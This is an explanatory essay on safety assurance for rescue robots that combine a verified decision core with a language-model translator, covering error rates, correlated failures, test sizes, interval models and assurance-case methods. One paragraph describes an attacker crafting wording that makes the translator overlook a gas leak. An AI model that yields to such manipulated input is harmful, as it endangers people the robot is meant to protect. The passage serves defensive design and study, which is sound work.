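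In their set-up, false alarms also make collisions more likely, which a table of error rates does not show. Every time the robot waits, it has to check again, and each check is another chance to miss a collision. In a simplified version, another object is always nearby, the robot is on a collision course at a quarter of its checks, and it waits at every warning. Over all predictions, the network misses 9.5 per cent of collisions and gives false alarms in 22 per cent of safe situations. At those rates, the robot collides on 3.9 per cent of its attempts to move on. Doubling the false-alarm rate would raise this to 5.4 per cent, even with the same miss rate.

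AgentGuard already applies probabilistic model checking to language-model agents, but reliable input figures are hard to find. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. One of the studies they cover found that monitoring reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65 per cent. If a monitor did equally well for the rescue robot, the risk over 50 decisions would fall from 9.5 to 3.4 per cent, but there is little reason to expect a figure measured on one kind of agent to hold for another. The same goes for ChatBDI's error rates, which were measured on different sentences and a different vocabulary, so the rescue team has to test its own translator.

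### Adding a second translator

Suppose the team adds a second translator with the same error rates, and the robot stops if either one reports a hazard. If their errors are independent, both miss a given hazard with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the risk over 50 decisions falls from 9.5 to about 0.2 per cent. If they always miss the same hazards, the risk stays at 9.5 per cent.

Real translators will be somewhere in between, so the important number is how many of the first translator's misses the second one shares:

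| Misses that the second translator shares | Both miss a given hazard | At least one missed hazard in 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 8% | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 2% | 9.5% |

The second row roughly matches the programs that Ron and colleagues tested, which failed together almost four times as often as independent programs would have. For two language models reading the same sentence, 50 per cent seems at least as plausible, because such models often make the same mistakes and omissions. The second translator would then roughly halve the risk, which is useful but far less than the fifty-fold reduction calculated by multiplying the error rates.

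Using two independent translators also causes more unnecessary stops. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, together they wrongly stop the robot in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent of safe decisions. Over a mission with 45 safe decisions, that is an average of 4.4 unnecessary stops, compared with 2.3 with one translator, and each stop delays the rescue of someone who is running out of air. Adding a second translator whose errors are fully correlated with the first's changes neither the number of unnecessary stops nor the number of accidents.

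Stopping whenever either translator reports a hazard is only one possible rule. Calinescu and colleagues prove that giving a controller the result of an additional check never makes the best available controller worse. The controller can ignore a useless check, and it can even use one that is always wrong by doing the opposite. A second translator should therefore do no harm if the team measures how often each combination of answers occurs and chooses the robot's response to each. The proof assumes that these measured frequencies are correct.

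### What 150 tests can establish

The 2 per cent miss rate came from only three misses in 150 tests. With 95 per cent confidence, the team can say only that the true rate is below about 5.1 per cent. At that rate, the risk over 50 decisions would be 23 per cent.

Even a perfect score on 150 independent tests would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the translator misses at most about 2 per cent of hazards. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)^150, which equals 0.05 when m ≈ 0.02. The 9.5 per cent risk is therefore also the upper limit that the team could claim after a perfect score.

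As a rule of thumb, if N tests produce no misses, the miss rate is below 3/N. To show that the risk over 50 decisions is below 1 per cent, the team would need about 1,500 hazard reports without a single miss. If only one report in ten mentions a hazard, the team would have to collect about 15,000 reports.

Testing two translators together takes even more reports. Confirming directly that both miss the same hazard only 0.04 per cent of the time would take about 7,500 hazard reports without a shared miss. The team could instead measure each translator on a few hundred reports and multiply the miss rates, but this assumes that the translators' misses are independent, which the larger test would check.

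### When the average describes nobody

These calculations all assume that the tests resemble the real reports. Păsăreanu and colleagues say explicitly that their images must be independent samples from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions must not change.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much can go wrong. They divided the taxiing images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far or turn too sharply within 40 steps, if it very probably started on the line and pointing straight ahead:

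| Light in the first and last 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Error rates averaged over all images | 30.7% |

The average is ten times too high for a sunny day and far too low for a dark one. The differences between the rows matter more than the absolute figures, which Watson and colleagues warn against taking too seriously because their model is coarse.

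A rescue translator's average error rate could hide a similar split. Suppose it misses 0.5 per cent of hazards in plain reports and 15.5 per cent in reports from people who speak a dialect that was rare in its training data. If one report in ten comes from a dialect speaker, the average is again 2 per cent. The risk over 50 decisions is 2.5 per cent at a site where everyone speaks plainly and 54 per cent in a village where everyone speaks the dialect.

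Errors that cluster like this do not make the average over all missions worse. The expected number of missed hazards per mission is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 however they are distributed, so at most 10 per cent of missions can have one or more. With these two kinds of site, 7.6 per cent do. That average might satisfy an insurer, but people in the village face a higher risk.

Watson and colleagues handle changing conditions with a rule that looks just like the formula for the 50 decisions. If the probability of an error in each stretch of the journey is at most ε, then over k stretches it is at most

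1 − (1 − ε)^k

The limit on the chance of failure in one stretch, ε, has to cover the worst condition the system may meet, from any starting position that the analysis allows. Each stretch also has to leave the system in an allowed position for the next. The bound then holds for any order of conditions. In bright light only, ε can be 0.01, which gives a chance of failure of at most 9.6 per cent over ten stretches. For any mixture of light and dark, ε has to be 0.306, and the bound reaches 84 per cent after five stretches. That bound is valid but too high to be of much use, except as a reason not to taxi in the dark.

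The starting position matters more than one might expect. In the other example, a model racing car, the error probability was 34 per cent for four left turns in a row and 51 per cent for a right turn, two straights and a left turn. The rescue robots could have the same problem if one mistranslation left them with a false belief that made the next mistranslation more harmful. The 50-decision formula does not account for this because it treats each decision as independent of the earlier ones.

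The miss rate on ordinary reports doesn't apply to manipulated text, because an attacker doesn't pick sentences at random. An attacker who finds a wording that makes the translator overlook a gas leak can use it every time, and one such report about a hazardous square is enough to make the robot lift there. The appropriate model is a Markov decision process in which the attacker chooses the translator's output. If the attacker controls the reports about even one hazardous square, the highest probability of `bad` is 100 per cent.

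### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval model partly addresses these problems by giving each uncertain transition a range of probabilities. The checker then calculates the lowest and highest probability of failure those ranges allow. Suppose the miss rate is between 0 and 5.1 per cent, as the three misses in 150 tests imply, and experienced rescuers think that between 5 and 20 per cent of decisions involve a hazard. The risk over 50 decisions is then between 0 and 40 per cent. This range is much less precise than the single figure of 9.5 per cent, but it reflects the uncertainty in both inputs.

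Using ranges can also avoid the need to assume that the translators' errors are independent. If two translators each miss exactly 2 per cent of hazards and nothing more is known, they miss the same hazard between 0 and 2 per cent of the time. The risk is therefore between 0 and 9.5 per cent, and the rate of unnecessary stops is between 5 and 10 per cent. Narrowing the range for shared misses requires running both translators on the same reports and counting the hazards that both miss.

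The calculations can be slow when many of the numbers are uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts in their confusion matrices into a confidence interval for the whole system. PRISM analysed 30 steps of taxiing with fixed probabilities in under a tenth of a second, but FACT could not analyse more than four steps in two hours.

To get that far, the researchers had to leave out errors that never appeared in their data. For example, the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but by the rule of thumb the true rate could still be up to 0.14 per cent. In the one case they could compare, which covered three steps, leaving out such errors made very little difference. It could matter a great deal for a rescue translator, because the error that never appeared in testing might be the missed gas leak.

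A range also has to contain the true value, and confidence intervals account only for random variation in the test sample. A team that tested its translator only on plain reports could get a very narrow range from thousands of them and still be wrong about the village. It would be better to calculate a separate range for each kind of report and have the checker use the worst mixture.

If text has been manipulated, the translator's miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The overall risk can still be usefully bounded if the robot has another source of information. For example, it might also carry a gas sensor that misses 2 per cent of hazards, and stop if either the sensor or the translator reports one. Manipulated text can't affect the sensor, so even if an attacker makes the translator miss every hazard, the risk over 50 decisions is at most 9.5 per cent.

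## How can one argument combine a proof with test results?

A fire service deciding whether to deploy the lifting robot needs one answer that draws on both the model checker's proof about the robot's choices and the rough error rate for its translator. Engineers set out this reasoning in an assurance case, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines as an organised argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use. When the concern is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

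An assurance case starts from a top claim about the whole system. Engineers split it into subclaims, and split those again, until each is small enough for a proof, a test report or a review to support it directly. They also state the context, meaning the conditions under which the claims should hold and outside which the argument doesn't apply.

### A case for the lifting robot

Suppose the top claim is that in a mission of 50 decisions, the chance of the robot lifting rubble beside a hazard is at most 23 per cent. The context is a region of ordinary houses, with a hazard at one decision in ten and survivors who report hazards in the languages the team tested. It also specifies one version of the language model, because a new version would need new tests. Three misses in 150 tests are not enough evidence for a limit below 23 per cent, although no fire service would accept a chance that high.

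| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The verified core never chooses to lift where it believes there is a hazard | A proof by AJPF that covers every permitted combination of predicates |
| The translator misses at most 5.1 per cent of the hazards that survivors mention | Tests on 150 recorded reports that mention a hazard |
| The vocabulary has a predicate for every hazard that matters | A review by experienced rescuers |

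The top claim depends on the proof, the translator's test results and the reviewers' hazard analysis. Suppose the reviewers overlooked a type of hazard that makes up one hazard in ten, and nothing else warns the robot about it. With the same translator, the risk over 50 decisions rises from 23 to 52 per cent. A translator that never missed anything would reduce it only to about 40 per cent. More work on the proof would not lower it, because the calculation already assumes that the core never makes a mistake.

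The same limit applies to confidence in the argument. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident in the claim about the core, 95 per cent in the one about the translator and 80 per cent in the one about the vocabulary. Her confidence that all three are true can't exceed 80 per cent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses two simple ways to combine such figures. One adds up the doubts, here 1 + 5 + 20 = 26 per cent, which leaves at least 74 per cent confidence. The other multiplies the three confidences, which gives 75 per cent if the claims are independent. Removing the 1 per cent doubt about the proof would raise either figure by about one point.

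These figures are matters of judgement. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lists subjectivity and difficulty of interpretation among the reasons few people have adopted such methods. But the upper limit does not depend on the method.

### The claims that join the branches

All three subclaims could be true and the robot could still lift beside a gas leak. As *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains, confidence in a conclusion depends on the inference as well as on the premises. Here the inference relies on at least five more claims:

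| Joining claim | How it could be false | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula captures the safety requirement | It covers gas in the square where the robot digs, but not in the next one | Rescuers and programmers work through examples together |
| The checked model matches the robot in use | The sister's position arrives before the gas warning, and the check assumed that they arrive together | Tests of the assembled robot with delayed messages |
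| The motors obey the core | The arm finishes its current lift after the core has decided to stop | Tests of the hardware |
| Survivors mention the hazards they know about, and they know about most of them | Nobody conscious is near the leak | Records of past rescues, compared with what crews found on site |
| The recorded reports resemble real ones | The speakers in the recordings were calm | Reports collected during real missions |

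If the assessor has a 4 per cent doubt about each of these, her total doubt rises from 26 to 46 per cent, an increase much larger than her 1 per cent doubt about the proof itself. Teams can easily overlook these claims because the programmer assumes that the warning arrives, and the person testing the translator assumes that the program uses it.

### Evidence for the translator

The best-known method for building such a case for a learned component is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

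1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that someone can measure, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Collect data and justify its quality.
4. Train a model and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Install it, test it in the system and monitor the assumptions behind its use.

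*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency braking system, reports 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. The guidance is still at version 1, and the 2025 paper keeps the same six stages.

AMLAS only partly suits the translator. Paterson and colleagues note that they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. Their data stage requires evidence that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A rescue team that buys a general-purpose language model can provide this evidence for its own test reports but not for the model's training data, which it has probably never seen. The argument therefore has to rely more on the later stages.

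For the fifth stage, Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be challenging and to over-represent difficult cases. Such data helps find faults, but a miss rate measured on it will probably overstate the rate on ordinary reports. A team that wants to estimate a mission's risk also needs a representative sample.

The more basic limit is in the first stage, where an AMLAS case rests on the explicit assumption that the component was given the right requirements. The evidence for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. If the requirements omit gas, a translator that can only output human(X,Y) could meet all of them, and the AMLAS case would not cover gas.

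### Evidence for the whole robot

The companion method, SACE, covers the whole system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues published version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* in July 2026. Over eight stages, a team describes the operating context, finds hazardous scenarios, works through requirements, design and failures, and verifies the system. One stage covers what happens when the system leaves its intended context. For example, the team would need evidence that if the lifter ended up in a collapsed paint factory, it would detect this and do something low-risk, such as stopping and radioing for help.

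The new version mainly revises the verification stage, the part that matters most for a BDI agent. A team can use testing, formal verification or both. If it uses formal verification, it has to show, in addition to a successful proof, that the properties capture the intent of the safety requirement, that the formal model represents the system and its surroundings well enough, and that the analysis itself is trustworthy. The first two of these correspond to the first two joining claims in the table. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods "with caution" for autonomous systems, and together with testing, because these claims are hard to support in a complicated environment.

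SACE has two gaps that matter here. It covers a single autonomous system and does not explicitly consider the extra risks when several work together, so the messages between searcher and lifter need a separate argument. It also assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, which can be hard to do. When the UK Law Commission asked the public how safe a self-driving car should be compared with human drivers, none of its three options won a majority.

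### Which hazards belong in the case?

Neither a proof nor a test can establish that the rescuers' list of hazards is complete. Fisher and colleagues point out that current certification often assumes that people can identify a finite set of hazards in advance, and that the set won't change over the system's lifetime. They think this assumption becomes untenable in complex environments, and more so when the system learns.

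Paterson and colleagues give a real example from a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer. During deployment, users found a hazard that had not been identified during design. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Someone counting only right and wrong diagnoses would have recorded this as a success. The rescue translator could fail in the same way if it correctly reported a gas leak in one square but omitted three others where the gas had already spread.

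Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for requirements in how people qualify for the same job. Developers can turn the abilities that examiners test, such as knowledge of the rules, into test scenarios or formal properties. Other abilities go untested because everyone is assumed to have them. A pilot may recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before, but no pilot's licence lists that skill. A rescuer who hears hissing beside a trapped woman has a similar ability. A robot's developers have to write such abilities down as requirements, or the robot will lack them and still pass every test.

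They also want regulators to specify how much work a system must do. An air traffic control system could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft, and a lifting robot could likewise satisfy its safety claim by never lifting anything. The robot's assurance case therefore needs another top claim, that it digs people out in time. Every extra guard added to support the safety claim makes this second claim harder to support.

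Their framework is a proposal for regulators, and no one can yet certify a robot under it. It separates low-level reactions, decisions that follow rules, and decisions based on principles when the rules no longer fit, so that engineers can verify each with a suitable method. A translator doesn't clearly belong to any of these layers, but it affects which rules apply and whether the robot detects that it needs to go beyond them.

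### Looking for reasons to doubt

An assurance case can have all the right parts and still argue for only one side. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a stricter approach, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), partly to counter this. They limit arguments to five kinds of building block, prefer steps whose conclusions follow strictly from their premises, and require a record of "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. For the rescue robot, one defeater might be that nobody on the review panel knew about industrial chemicals.

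Under this approach, evidence must both support a claim and distinguish it from its alternatives. A passed model check does this well for the core, because a program that lifted despite a warning would have failed. But the program would pass regardless of the translator's miss rate, so the check provides no evidence about the translator.

Some engineers measure progress by counting defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score in which 6|8 means a team has resolved six of the eight defeaters it found. The score gives a doubt about gas the same weight as a doubt about paperwork, and a team that searches more thoroughly may score worse. Assurance 2.0 instead requires people to accept unresolved defeaters explicitly before they complete the case. For the robot, someone would have to accept explicitly that the team doesn't know whether the vocabulary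 covers industrial sites.

### Standards from 2024 to 2026

The most relevant recent standards document is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024. According to *ML Assurance and Data Governance* (2026), it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. The rescue robots could involve all three, because the translator passes on warnings, a simple gas detector could stop the arm, and a language model may have drafted the plans. But the document is a technical report, which provides information rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it.

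ISO/IEC 5259-5:2025 covers how organisations govern data quality, and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers how they manage AI in general. A company could satisfy both and still ship a poor translator. ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific, covering safety and AI in road vehicles, and Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has supported that work. A rescue team could borrow from it, but would have to argue that methods meant for cars suit a robot that listens to frightened people.

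### Putting the proof in one component

Luckcuck and colleagues' architecture for hazardous environments concentrates formal evidence in one place. A BDI agent makes the executive decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next, and AJPF can verify them. All sensor information passes through the agent's part of the system, where an "explainer" stores it and answers questions. They have not built the system yet. Their worked example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store and has to keep its distance from the drums.

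This approach uses explanations instead of proofs for the components outside the agent. If the rover turns back because of an obstacle, it could show the operator the camera image behind that belief. The operator could then catch a perception error, but the image wouldn't show how often such errors occur.

In another example, an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, and it answers that its map shows the waypoint too close to a drum. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that asking such questions in simulation could provide confidence that the complete robot "will not be dangerous if used in field tests". This claim is too strong, because the questions test whether the rover obeys its rules, but safety in a field test also depends on the map. If the map puts a drum in the wrong place, the rover will refuse to visit a safe waypoint, accept a dangerous one, and give a logical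 explanation for both.

*ACCESS* (2024) uses an autonomous underwater vehicle as its example. The assurance case covers the whole vehicle, and formal verification evidence for the safety controller is one part of it.

### Does the proof lend confidence that the rest has not earned?

The overreach in the rover example illustrates a more general objection to hybrid agents. "Formally verified" sounds impressive, and people may apply it to the whole robot when only the core has been verified. Dantas and colleagues use the term "false-assurance problem" for a related danger, in which a check succeeds but the requirement was mistranslated. Safety cases may make this worse. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that critics have long complained of confirmation bias in safety cases, and a team that wants to deploy its robot has a strong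 incentive to emphasize the proof.

Splitting the argument exposes the missing evidence. The fire service can then see that the claim about the vocabulary depends on one meeting with some rescuers, whereas without the split it might see only that the robot completed 40 trial missions without an accident. The split can also lead to a better design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that when people need very high confidence, testing alone is not enough and they must thoroughly understand the critical components. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so a team that needs very high confidence has to design the system so that safety does not depend on the translator, for example by adding independent sensors that can stop the arm.

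I​n principle the reply is right, because nothing in the logic of the case allows the proof to compensate for a weak branch. But the objection is about how people read these cases, and logic can't settle that. An experiment could. Researchers could plant the same flaw in three versions of the robot's case, such as translator tests that leave out a local dialect, and give each version to a different group of safety assessors:

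- a split case with a proof about the core
- a split case with ordinary tests of the core instead
- a case based only on trials of the whole robot

If the proof misleads people, assessors who see it should find the flaw less often than those who see ordinary tests. If splitting helps, both groups with a split case should do better than the third. Both effects could be real, in which case teams should keep the split and present the proof less prominently. Comparing how often the groups find the flaw is fairer than comparing their overall confidence, because a proof justifies somewhat more confidence in the core than tests do.

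Records from real missions would provide a harder test. After every accident or near miss, investigators could check which claim had failed and whether the team had already marked it as weak. If most failures came from claims marked as weak, the split would have correctly shown where the argument was likely to fail. If most came from unwritten claims connecting the parts of the argument, its tidy structure would have given the fire service unjustified confidence.
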